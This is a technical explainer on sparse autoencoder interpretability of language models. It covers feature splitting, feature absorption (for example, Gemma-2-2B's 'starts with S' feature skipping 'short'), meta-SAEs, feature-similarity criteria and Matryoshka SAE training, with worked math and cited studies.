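Feature splitting happens largely because the SAE's training objective penalizes the total size of the activations. Suppose that a model represents "dog" by one direction and adds a direction at right angles to it for "labrador", and that both have length one. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction has to activate both on a labrador, for a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. An SAE with enough features for every breed can therefore lower its penalty without losing accuracy by using one combined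 feature per breed, which leaves no inputs that need a general "dog" feature. Combined features also help a Top-k SAE, because each takes up one of the k places instead of two.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a more general result for an idealized SAE. An optimal set of features never contains two features with different directions where one fires only when the other does, so it can't contain both "dog" and "labrador". Splitting removes such a pair by giving each breed its own feature, and absorption removes it by stopping "dog" from firing on labradors. Trained SAEs may not reach this optimum, but Dorrell checked every pair among 3,700 features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and found no violations. Dorrell did find some when running the same SAE on French and German text and on computer code. In the code, one feature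 fired on stray spaces in general and another only on some of those in nested indentation. So whether one feature is a special case of another depends partly on the text the SAE is run on.

If the training objective works against general features, their absence from a large SAE is poor evidence that the model lacks the general concept. A split is also poor evidence that the narrower labels name real distinctions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe an experiment on artificial data with exactly two sources, each a round cloud of points with no finer structure. A randomly constructed set of 1,000 features scored better on reconstruction and sparsity combined than the best set of two. Dorrell shows that with enough features, one optimal solution has a separate feature for every example, although examples that differ only in strength can share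 one and those closest to the SAE's baseline need none.

Shi and colleagues also report a case from GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. An attribute with only two possible values was spread over at least ten features, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no evident theme. Although the narrower labels added information in the base64 case, here a single label for the attribute would predict more than labels for the individual features.

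### Two features for the letter L

Splitting is hard to measure with base64 because a program can't easily tell which strings are base64. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) instead used the first letter of a token, for which the correct answer is known. It studied Gemma-2-2B using Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs.

"A is for Absorption" counts feature splits using linear probes. The researchers first trained a probe on all the features of a sparse autoencoder, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and ranked the features by weight. They then trained an ordinary probe on the top feature alone, another on the top two, and so on up to 15, and measured each probe's F1 score on held-out tokens. If adding a feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted a split. They chose this threshold after looking at clear cases, in which F1 rose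 by 0.05 to 0.1.

The letter L is one of the clear cases of feature splitting. In an SAE with about 16,000 features on the model's earliest layer, feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", such as "la" and "li", and feature 7657 fires on tokens that start with an uppercase "L", such as "LIFT". F1 rose markedly when the probe could use two features instead of one. For the letter N, F1 hardly changed, so one feature was enough.

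An uneven split would explain why a feature that supplies all the capitals raises F1 by only 0.1. If both features had perfect precision and 80 per cent of the tokens starting with L were lowercase, F1 would rise from 0.89 to 1.00. By the same arithmetic, the method can miss small fragments, because a feature that supplied only the last 3 per cent of tokens would add 0.015, too little to be counted. The method also can't establish that the two features were once one, because a rise in F1 is evidence only that the second feature adds information about the letter. Confirming a split in the original sense would require a smaller SAE in which a single feature covers both capitals and lowercase.

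Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of split harmless, since both features are easy to find and either description may be more useful, depending on the purpose. In this case, the general label "starts with L" fully describes the two features together, because every "L" is either uppercase or lowercase. It is still a poor label for feature 7112 alone, because a reader would wrongly expect "London" to activate it.

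### What the old label has to predict

Zhang and colleagues express splitting in terms of sets. Let N be the inputs on which the broad feature fires, and N₁ to Nₘ the inputs on which the narrower ones fire. A split means that

N ≈ N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₘ, with little overlap between any two of the narrower sets.

This is an OR list, like the formulas for vision neurons, and the condition doesn't involve labels. It could hold for ten fragments with no common theme as well as for the uppercase and lowercase forms of a letter. Before calling the old label an abstraction of the new features, someone would have to confirm the split by measuring the IoU between N and the union and the overlap between the narrower sets. They would then need the label's precision for each narrower feature and its recall for the whole group to check whether the label fits the list.

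If the known examples for the label "base64" all encode text, someone could test the label on strings that encode sound or images. At least one feature in the group should fire on them if the label is right. Ablation would then show whether the model uses the features in the same way across cases. Chanin and colleagues' experiments offer a suitable task, in which the model has to name the first letter of a given word. If "starts with L" describes how the model uses both feature 7112 and feature 7657, removing 7112 on "lamp" and removing 7657 on "London" should each make the model less likely to answer "L".

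The general label is less justified when the narrower features don't cover the whole concept. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe an SAE with separate features for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation, although punctuation may be the category the model actually uses. They offer this as an illustration, not a measurement. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes splitting with nearly the same example. Someone who searches such an SAE's labels for "punctuation" will find nothing and may conclude that the model has no such concept. Grouping the three features under "punctuation" can also mislead, because the label implies that one of them will fire on a semicolon, and probably none will.

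A linear probe could help show whether the model itself has the general concept, even if the SAE has no single feature for it. If a probe trained only on commas and periods also detected semicolons and brackets, the model's activations would contain something that punctuation marks share. "Punctuation" would then be a good label for a direction in the model, even though it doesn't describe any SAE feature well.

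### Breaking up an "Einstein" feature

A larger SAE can also combine concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. Six features can cover them, but two have to fire on a blue square. With nine features, one for each combination, only one has to fire. "Blue square" is a special case of both "blue" and "square", so the features don't form a tree with a single general label above each specific one. Bricken and colleagues similarly saw features both split and merge from one SAE size to the next.

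To look for such combinations in GPT-2 small, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the first one's decoder directions. The meta-SAE learned to rebuild each of the 49,152 feature directions from about four of 2,304 new directions. A language model then described what the features that share a new direction have in common.

One of the 49,152 features fires on Albert Einstein. Its parts include science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Chanin and colleagues summarize an earlier version of the result as "German", "Physicist" and "starts with E". The parts of a rugby feature include sports activities, words starting with R, and references to Ireland.

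The parts come from the decoder direction, but the encoder determines when the feature fires, so the parts are not necessarily a list of conditions that together make it fire. If they were, the "Einstein" feature should also fire on Paul Ehrlich, a famous German scientist whose surname also starts with E. Similarly, Ireland is one of the parts of the rugby feature but plainly not a condition for it to fire. The label "Einstein" may therefore describe more accurately when the feature fires, while the list of parts may better describe what it has in common with other features. The meta-SAE also explains only about 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the parts may leave out whatever distinguishes Einstein from Ehrlich.

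Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asking which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random features, and because the descriptions of the parts were based on the features that contain them, probably including the correct one.

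### Is there one correct level of detail?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", and that a smaller SAE summarizes them. On this view, "base64" summarizes finer features that the model really has, and the right level of detail exists even if nobody has reached it. Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members can't be divided further. They argue that no single size of SAE provides a canonical set.

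Their evidence on completeness comes from adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the added feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Features whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE tended to lower the error. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE had no close match in an SAE half the size, including one for the phrase "make sure". A larger SAE thus divides old labels and also adds features for things that the smaller one missed.

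Leask and colleagues' evidence that features aren't atomic comes from a meta-SAE. They conclude that no single SAE size gives the correct set of features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They add that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

Shi and colleagues point out that the 0.7 cutoff divides a continuous range of similarities, and that the meta-SAE rebuilds directions without testing activations or interventions. The results therefore don't show which units the model itself uses. A meta-SAE also has a limit on how many directions it may combine, so its parts may reflect that limit, just as the original features reflect the limit of the original SAE.

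Others have looked for conditions under which the number of features stops growing. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer with a finer ruler. In a toy task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features, the count levelled off as the SAEs grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak. Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter in sparser SAEs, which seems to conflict with this result, but they counted the features for one concept rather than all the features in use. Language models also have no known limit to check the count against.

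*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives a stronger reply by decomposing the model's weights instead of its activations. The number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 however many the researchers allowed. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to the number allowed. This is good evidence that endless splitting comes from the method. It doesn't show that the 7,000 components are the model's own units or that each has an accurate short label.

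Whether there is one correct level is therefore still an open question, but the size of an SAE can't settle it. Choosing a label requires knowing what it will be used for, as well as which feature it describes. "Starts with L" is probably the right level for predicting how the model spells, while the two narrower labels are better for predicting whether it will write a capital letter.

### When two features count as the same

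If there were a unique set of features, training the SAE again would have to recover it, and checking this requires a rule for when two features count as the same. Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs of the same size from different random starting points. Shi and colleagues report that 94 per cent of the features in one had a match in the other, where a match means that the two features' directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

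Direction is only one possible criterion. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare it with two others. Activation similarity measures how far two features fire together. If hⱼ and hₖ are their activations and E is the average over inputs, it equals

E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] · E[hₖ²]).

Causal similarity compares how removing each feature in turn changes the model's output on each input. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the similarity criteria can disagree completely. Two features can have the same direction but never fire together, or fire in perfect proportion even though their directions are at right angles.

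Their idealized model of a split shows how comparing features by direction and by activation can give different results. A broad feature splits into narrower ones that keep its direction, and each matches its activation on a separate part of the inputs. The narrower features are all identical to the broad one by direction, but their activations don't overlap with each other. The activation similarity of each to the broad feature is the square root of its share of the broad feature's total squared activation, which is 0.71 for two equal halves and 0.32 for ten equal parts. Someone who looked in the larger SAE for the single best match to the old feature would find only weak candidates, even though the group reproduces it exactly, so the old label has to be compared with the whole group.

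Causal similarity is also zero for two features that never fire together, because on every input at least one of them is inactive and removing it changes nothing. Features 7112 and 7657 could have identical effects on spelling and still score close to zero. To learn whether the model uses them in similar ways, a researcher would have to compare the effects of removing each one on inputs where it fires.

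Suvorikova and colleagues compare whole SAEs by distributing each feature's average squared activation over the features of the other SAE, favoring those that fire on the same inputs. They applied this to SAEs trained from different starting points on a tiny model trained on children's stories. Two of these SAEs each had a feature with "mom", "dad" and "my" among its top tokens. On stories about family, 98.75 per cent of the first feature's average squared activation went to the second, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of what the second received. Someone reading only the top tokens would probably give both features the same label, although the match accounts for little more than half of the second.

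Such shares also depend on the text, differing significantly between stories about family and stories about animals in 91 of 120 tests. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that the shares don't establish that two features have the same meaning or the same effect on the output, and their study doesn't compare labels. McCann's test for telling similar features apart would suit the "mom" and "dad" pair, since stories that activate only one of the two could show whether the features need different labels.

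## Feature absorption and the "starts with S" feature that skips "short"

When a feature for the letter L splits into one for capitals and one for lowercase, every token that starts with L still activates a feature about the letter. In feature absorption, a term from Chanin and colleagues, the general feature remains but does not activate on certain instances, and a more specific feature activates instead. A label written from the general feature's examples will look right because those examples never include the missed instances.

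Their main case comes from a Gemma Scope SAE trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. It has about 16,000 features, with an average of 59 active on each token. To find its feature for the letter S, they first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a token's first letter from the model's activations, using tokens whose first letters were known. The probe learns a direction for S, and the further an activation points along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to S. They then picked the SAE feature whose encoder was best aligned with this direction, feature 6510. It has an F1 of 0.81 as a classifier for tokens that start with S, so "starts with S" looks like a fair label.

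In a sample text with several tokens that start with S, feature 6510 fired on all of them except "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can name its first letter, so the activations do contain the information. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "SHORT", fires on it instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly. A feature's contribution along a direction is its activation multiplied by this cosine, so feature 1085 adds about as much "starts with S" to the reconstruction of "short" as feature 6510 adds for other words.

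### Ablating feature 1085

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this contribution by giving the model prompts with worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", that ended with the word to be tested. They ablated one SAE feature at a time on that word and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct letter. They calculated this preference as the correct letter's logit (the raw score from which the model computes the letter's probability) minus the average logit of the other 25 letters.

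Ablating feature 1085 on "short" lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other feature had an effect below 0.5. A drop of 6 divides the odds of "S" against a typical other letter by about 400.

This result could arise because feature 1085 carries the first letter directly, or because it only encodes that the word is "short" and later layers work out the spelling. To distinguish these explanations, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from feature 1085 and repeated the ablation, which now tested only the rest of the feature's direction. The effect almost disappeared, so the model was relying on the small component along the probe direction, and the much larger component about the word itself hardly mattered for this task. As Shi and colleagues point out, the experiment establishes absorption for one feature in one SAE.

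### Why sparsity favors the gap

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction w₁ and "short" by a direction w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. The input is 0 with probability 0.75, w₁ (some other S word) with probability 0.20, and w₁ + w₂ (the word "short") with probability 0.05. An SAE with two features can reconstruct all three inputs exactly in either of these ways.

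| Input | Probability | Activations of separate features (S, "short") | Activations of absorbing features (S, "short") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| w₁ | 0.20 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| w₁ + w₂ | 0.05 | 1, 1 | 0, √2 |

As in the "labrador" example, absorption reduces the total activation on "short" from 2 to √2. The average total activation is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 with separate features and 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.271 with absorption, so the sparsity penalty favors absorption. Absorption also reduces the average number of active features from 0.30 to 0.25.

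The S feature can skip "short" because an SAE's encoder and decoder are separate. Its decoder still writes w₁, but its encoder reads w₁ − w₂. Using the dot product and replacing negative values with zero, this gives

(w₁ − w₂) · w₁ = 1 for other S words, and

(w₁ − w₂) · (w₁ + w₂) = 1 − 1 = 0 for "short".

The other feature reads √2 w₂ and writes (w₁ + w₂)/√2. On "short", its activation is √2, which rebuilds w₁ + w₂ exactly.

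Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the specific feature can absorb any fraction of w₁, and the penalty falls steadily as the fraction rises. They don't fix the length of the decoder directions, so the penalty for full absorption is 0.25 in their version instead of 0.271. Shi and colleagues caution that the proof compares only one family of SAEs and doesn't establish that the best possible SAE absorbs. A short argument does establish this for exact reconstruction with directions of length one. A weighted sum of such directions can't be longer than the sum of their activations, so the activations that rebuild w₁ + w₂, which has length √2, must sum to at least √2. The absorbing features achieve this minimum.

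Chanin and colleagues found the same solution in a trained SAE. They trained a four-feature SAE on data generated from four known directions in a 50-dimensional space. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE learned an absorbing pair for those two and still recovered the other two. The SAE had a feature available for each direction, and no two directions overlapped, so absorption can occur without a shortage of features or superposition.

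The reduction in the sparsity penalty also depends on how strong the specific direction is. If "short" contributes a·w₂ instead of w₂, the penalty on that word is 1 + a with separate features and √(1 + a²) with an absorbing feature. The reduction is 0.59 for a = 1 and 0.90 for a = 4.9, close to the S feature's full penalty of 1. At a = 4.9, the absorbing feature fires five times as strongly as the S feature and has a fifth of the S feature's alignment with w₁, as in the measurements for feature 1085. Subtracting only about a fifth of w₂ from the S feature's encoder then brings its activation on "short" to zero. A general feature can therefore skip many strongly represented words with only a small adjustment to its encoder for each.

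In Top-k SAEs, the general feature often responds to a token but is cut because other features score higher instead. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which a more specific feature fired and the letter feature didn't. In SAEs that keep 20 features per token, the letter feature's score before the cut was positive on 85 to 96 per cent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for a random feature. But it usually ranked far below the cutoff. In SAEs that keep 80 or more features per token, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900.

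### When the general feature fires weakly

The toy example assumes that the two directions always occur at the same relative strength. Suvorikova and colleagues make the same assumption in their formal model of absorption, where the general and specific activations are proportional wherever both are present. If the ratio varies, a single combined direction can't reproduce every mixture, and the SAE needs a correction.

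Chanin and colleagues tested this by varying the strength of the general direction. The general feature fired at 1.00 when the general direction occurred alone, but at only 0.22 when both directions were present at strength 1. Reducing the general direction's strength to 0.90 lowered this to 0.12, and at 0.75 the feature did not fire at all. They call the weaker firing partial absorption. It also occurred when the specific direction appeared without the general one 5 per cent of the time. In that case, the general feature fired at 0.67 when both were present.

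Under partial absorption, recall depends heavily on the activation threshold. With a threshold of zero, an activation of 0.22 counts as the feature firing, so there is no gap. If only strong activations count, the gap is the same as under full absorption.

### The absorption rate

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues counted it for every letter. They first used the test for splitting described earlier to find all the main features for a letter, so that a capital missing from a lowercase feature doesn't count as absorbed. They then collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these features fired, and estimated the effect of ablating each feature active on them. A token counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect meets two conditions:

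- its cosine similarity with the probe direction is above 0.025, and
- its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next feature.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens starting with that letter that the probe classifies correctly. If the probe classifies 1,000 S tokens correctly, the main features miss 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 meet both conditions, the rate is 6 per cent. For letters with more than 200 missed tokens, the researchers tested a random sample of 200.

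Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases and report that any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, or any lead between 0.5 and 3.0, should work about as well. The cosine condition is weak by itself, because in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space two random directions have a cosine above 0.025 about one time in nine. Most of the evidence for absorption therefore comes from the ablation. The rate misses partial absorption and absorption split across several features, so Chanin and colleagues regard it as an underestimate. Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of the false positives that might offset this.

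Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates. Shi and colleagues put the highest averages at about 0.35. The rate had no obvious pattern across layers but varied widely between letters. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including Top-k SAEs on Llama. In SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 features made absorption worse for every design except one that trains general features separately.

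Zhang and colleagues found large differences in absorption rate between SAE designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In Top-k SAEs with about 65,000 features, 20 to 40 of them active per token, the rate was 22 to 32 per cent. It was at most 2.4 per cent in Top-k SAEs with 160 or more active features per token, and at most 7.8 per cent in standard SAEs. But a low rate doesn't mean the label is accurate. In the sparsest standard SAEs, the main features fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of a letter's tokens, and the rate stayed low because no other feature carried the letter on the tokens they missed.

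Making an SAE less sparse creates another problem for the label, as shown by the following averages over the 26 letters for Top-k SAEs with about 65,000 features.

| Measure | 40 active per token | 160 active | 640 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the letter's tokens on which only a more specific feature fires | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Precision of the main letter feature | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
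| F1 of the main letter feature | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Number of letters for which that feature fires on at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

The label "starts with S" is too broad with 40 active features, where the feature skips many S words, and too narrow with 640, where it responds to about nine letters. The middle setting has the best F1, but more than half of the tokens that activate the letter feature there start with another letter. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, where sparse SAEs tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, and less sparse ones the reverse. They caution against looking for one best setting, because the best setting differs by letter.

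### Why the measurements stop at layer 17

Ablation can detect absorption only in layers where the model still uses the first-letter information at the word's position. By around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Ablating a feature on "short" after that point has almost no effect on the answer, even if the feature has absorbed the S direction. Chanin and colleagues therefore report rates only for layers 0 to 17, although they expect absorption to continue in later layers.

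They also describe a version without ablation, which measures how much of the activation's component along the probe direction comes from the suspected feature. SAEBench uses this version, and *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes it as more consistent across layers. Zhang and colleagues required a share of at least 40 per cent. The method is also faster, but a high share is evidence only that the feature adds information about the letter to the activation, not that the model uses that information.

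### Which words the feature skips

If the words a feature skips had something in common, a slightly longer label could exclude them. Zhang and colleagues found a case where this partly works. In a Top-k SAE with about 4,000 features, the S feature, number 3477, has a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.77, and it missed 682 of the S tokens used for testing. Other features had absorbed 486 of these, and feature 2108 alone had absorbed 306, including "stasis", "stens" and "STOR". Feature 2108 responds to the letters "st", so "starts with S but usually not with St" would be a better label for the S feature, though it would explain fewer than half of the misses.

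The exceptions are more scattered in wide, sparse SAEs. In the Top-k SAE with about 65,000 features and 40 active per token, each letter had about 79 absorbing features, and about 26 of them accounted for half of the absorbed tokens. Most absorbing features respond to a word or word stem, often along with its translations, such as "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor", so the exceptions as a group have no common spelling or meaning. The label "starts with S, unless a more specific feature takes over" is short and roughly true, but to apply it to a new word, a reader would have to know what other features the SAE contains and how strongly they respond.

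The absorbing features also don't fully fit the toy example, because many of them aren't special cases of the letter. Only 56 per cent of the tokens that activate feature 2108 start with S. Others have "st" later in the token, as in "isStatic" and "RestController". In the six Top-k SAEs with the most absorption, about half of the absorbing features' tokens didn't start with the relevant letter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption happens where two concepts overlap and the SAE uses the more specific one. They also report that none of 7,067 absorbing features lies inside its letter feature, but this partly follows from the definition, since a feature counts as absorbing only if it fires where the letter feature doesn't. The toy example explains how absorption benefits an SAE, but not why it involves features with so many tokens that don't start with the letter.

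### What the feature writes and when it fires

In the toy SAE, "starts with S" exactly describes what the general feature writes, because its decoder direction is w₁. But the label wrongly implies that the feature fires on "short", which it skips because its encoder reads w₁ − w₂. The label for feature 6510 also describes its output usefully but misses a gap in its input. Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature for words about reputation, which had a simple effect but no simple description of its inputs.

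The label "short" for feature 1085 describes well when the feature fires but omits that it also writes part of the S direction. A reader therefore wouldn't expect ablating it to stop the model from identifying a word's first letter. They would expect that from ablating feature 6510, labeled "starts with S", but on the word "short" ablating 6510 does nothing because its activation is already zero.

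Chanin and colleagues ran a wider experiment that could reveal such failures. They set the feature for a token's first letter to zero, raised the feature for another letter to its usual level and checked whether the model named the new letter. With the best SAEs, on layers 7 to 9, much of the probability moved to the new letter on average, but it moved completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would explain some of the cases where nothing moved, because the absorbing feature would still supply the original letter. They don't report how many of the failures have this cause.

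Feature 6510's label may therefore be good enough for someone who wants to add "starts with S" to the model's activations, but not for someone who wants to detect every S word. A search through labels would not show that feature 1085 is also needed. Chanin and colleagues are most concerned about uses such as monitoring for bias or deception, where a feature that misses some cases could give false reassurance.

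### Is the probe a fair reference?

The absorption rate uses a probe as the standard for whether a concept is present. Shi and colleagues point out that a probe direction isn't the model's own unit. Researchers chose the concept, labeled the examples and trained a classifier on them, and the classifier can succeed even if the model doesn't organize the information in the same way. The model might represent "short" as a specific word, spelling included, and have no general unit for S words that includes it. If so, it would be a mistake to expect feature 6510 to fire on "short", because not firing would accurately reflect the model.

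The second ablation is the best answer to the objection in the case of "short". Removing the probe direction from feature 1085 eliminated nearly all of its effect on the answer, so the model does use something along that direction to spell this word. The absorption rate provides a less complete answer for other tokens. It requires the absorbing feature to have a large effect on the model's answer, but the researchers report removing the probe direction only for "short".

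Zhang and colleagues offer another reply by measuring absorption without a probe. They ranked features by how much more strongly they fire on tokens that start with a given letter than on other tokens, and chose the main features from this ranking. They counted a token as absorbed if a more specific feature fired on it and no main feature did. Across Top-k SAEs, this measure correlated at 0.993 with the absorption rate computed using the probe, so absorption is not an artifact of how the probe was trained. But the new measure still uses first letters as the concepts, so it can't show whether the model itself divides words up by first letter.

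Other results from the same study partly support the objection. As the region for "b" showed earlier, the SAE's concept isn't quite the human one. The model also represents a letter weakly on many of the tokens that the letter's best-covering feature misses. The feature for "b" misses Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", and the feature for "m" misses a similar group. Even among the verbs that the probe classifies correctly, only 1 of 84 for "b" and 6 of 243 for "m" met the criteria for absorption. Overall, absorption accounted for only 19 per cent of the tokens that such features missed. In many of the remaining cases, the feature's inactivity may accurately reflect what the model represents.

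The toy experiments avoid the problem because the researchers chose the directions that generated the data. They show that an SAE can misdescribe data whose structure is known. A language model's structure isn't known, and Shi and colleagues warn against applying the result to one without evidence that its structure resembles that of the toy data.

This dispute affects what is at fault more than whether the label is accurate. "Short" starts with S, so a reader who takes "starts with S" as a description of when feature 6510 fires will wrongly expect it to fire on "short". This is true whether the SAE has hidden a general unit or the model never had one.

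### Concepts other than spelling

First letters are convenient because a program can check the answer for every token, but they are an unusual kind of concept. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates absorption with a geographic example, in which one feature responds to India and another to Asia except India. The toy derivation doesn't depend on letters, so absorption should also occur with other kinds of concepts, and a few studies from 2026 have looked for it.

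The closest counterpart to the spelling test, in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), extends it to families of concepts in GPT-2. For first letters, the researchers used probes to select up to ten main features per letter, then measured how much of the probe direction other features supplied when the main ones fell short. This score doesn't come from ablations, so even a high value can't show that GPT-2 uses the absorbed directions, whereas the experiment on "short" did show this for Gemma-2-2B.

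Zhang and colleagues compared each of 16 lists of English words, such as weekdays and months, with a broader group such as "time". For each list and each group, they took the smallest feature region that covered most of the words. In 60 per cent of the pairs, neither region contained the other, compared with 13 per cent when they replaced the list with a random subset of the group. A feature labelled "time" may therefore fail to respond to many weekdays. This resembles the pattern for letters, but the researchers didn't test whether the weekday features write the "time" direction, so it isn't yet evidence of absorption in the same sense.

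Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, using SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160m. Their results need care because they use "absorption" for nearly the reverse outcome, in which a shared direction such as "fruit" replaces separate features for apples, bananas and pears. In their idealized model, k members of a family are active together, and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α. Separate features cost λk, where λ is the penalty for each active feature. A single shared feature costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

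λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With two active members, the threshold is 2α², and it falls towards α² as more become active. With only one active member, the shared feature is never the better option. Where it is the better option, a label such as "fruit" would be accurate for it, but nothing in the SAE would distinguish an apple from a pear.

The evidence from the trained SAEs is mixed. The researchers preregistered a test of whether words from one family share the same most active feature. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the estimated threshold but found +0.41, which they traced mostly to differences in family size. They then developed a measure based on decoder directions and fixed it before testing it on new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. This result supports their account of how SAEs arrange directions for related nouns. It provides little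 evidence about when a feature labelled "fruit" will fire, because the test based on active features failed.

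## Training methods that try to keep general features whole

A feature for female words can fail to fire on particular names, just as a first-letter feature can fail to fire on particular words. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model for children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature fires on female words, including "she", "her", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fires on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name now has its own feature.

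The sparsity penalty rewards feature absorption, so several groups have changed how they train SAEs. Some make the general features reconstruct the input without the specific ones, some let a specific feature fire only when a general one does, and one penalizes features whose directions overlap.

### How "corgi" contains "dog"

These designs assume that the model has a general concept to recover. The best-known evidence comes from Kiho Park and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that a language model represents a specific concept by adding a refinement to a general one. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, a group that includes Park, write the result as

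"corgi" = "dog" + "corgi | dog",

where the last term is the vector that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Call the two vectors on the right d and c. They are at right angles, so d · c = 0 and

d · (d + c) = d · d.

The same is true of greyhounds and of any breed nobody has tested. A feature that depends only on the direction d would respond equally to all of them, so "dog" would be an abstraction. The earlier toy example, in which "short" is w₁ + w₂, has the same structure.

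Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that the right angles are only approximate and come from a simpler process. Words that are close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. For a small family tree of organisms, their fitted measure of co-occurrence drops to about 29 per cent of its previous value with each step along the tree. They prove that if co-occurrence depends only on distance along the tree, the main directions of the resulting word vectors first separate large branches, such as plants from animals, and then smaller ones, such as birds from fish. They found this pattern in word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence, and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token.

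A direction that comes from co-occurrence may follow topics instead of categories, which matters for how it is labeled. A "dog" direction might respond to "kennel" as well as to an unfamiliar breed. Park's evidence is also narrower than its use in SAE design suggests. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park's evidence covers only the unembedding layer and concepts that fit in a single token, which excludes pairs such as Babe Ruth and baseball player. Most SAEs read activations from the middle of a model, where the same geometry may or may not hold.

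### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its features in a fixed order and trains several reconstructions at once. The first uses only a small group at the start of the list, the next uses a larger group that includes the first, and the last uses every feature. If x is the activation to be rebuilt and x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, training minimizes the sum

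Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

over the chosen sizes m, with sparsity imposed separately. The early features have to be useful without the later ones, so they tend to be general.

In the toy example, suppose the smallest group contains only the S feature. If this feature skips "short", the smallest reconstruction is empty for that word and its squared error is 2. If the feature fires, the error is 1. Absorption still improves sparsity, but it now also increases reconstruction error, which it didn't do before.

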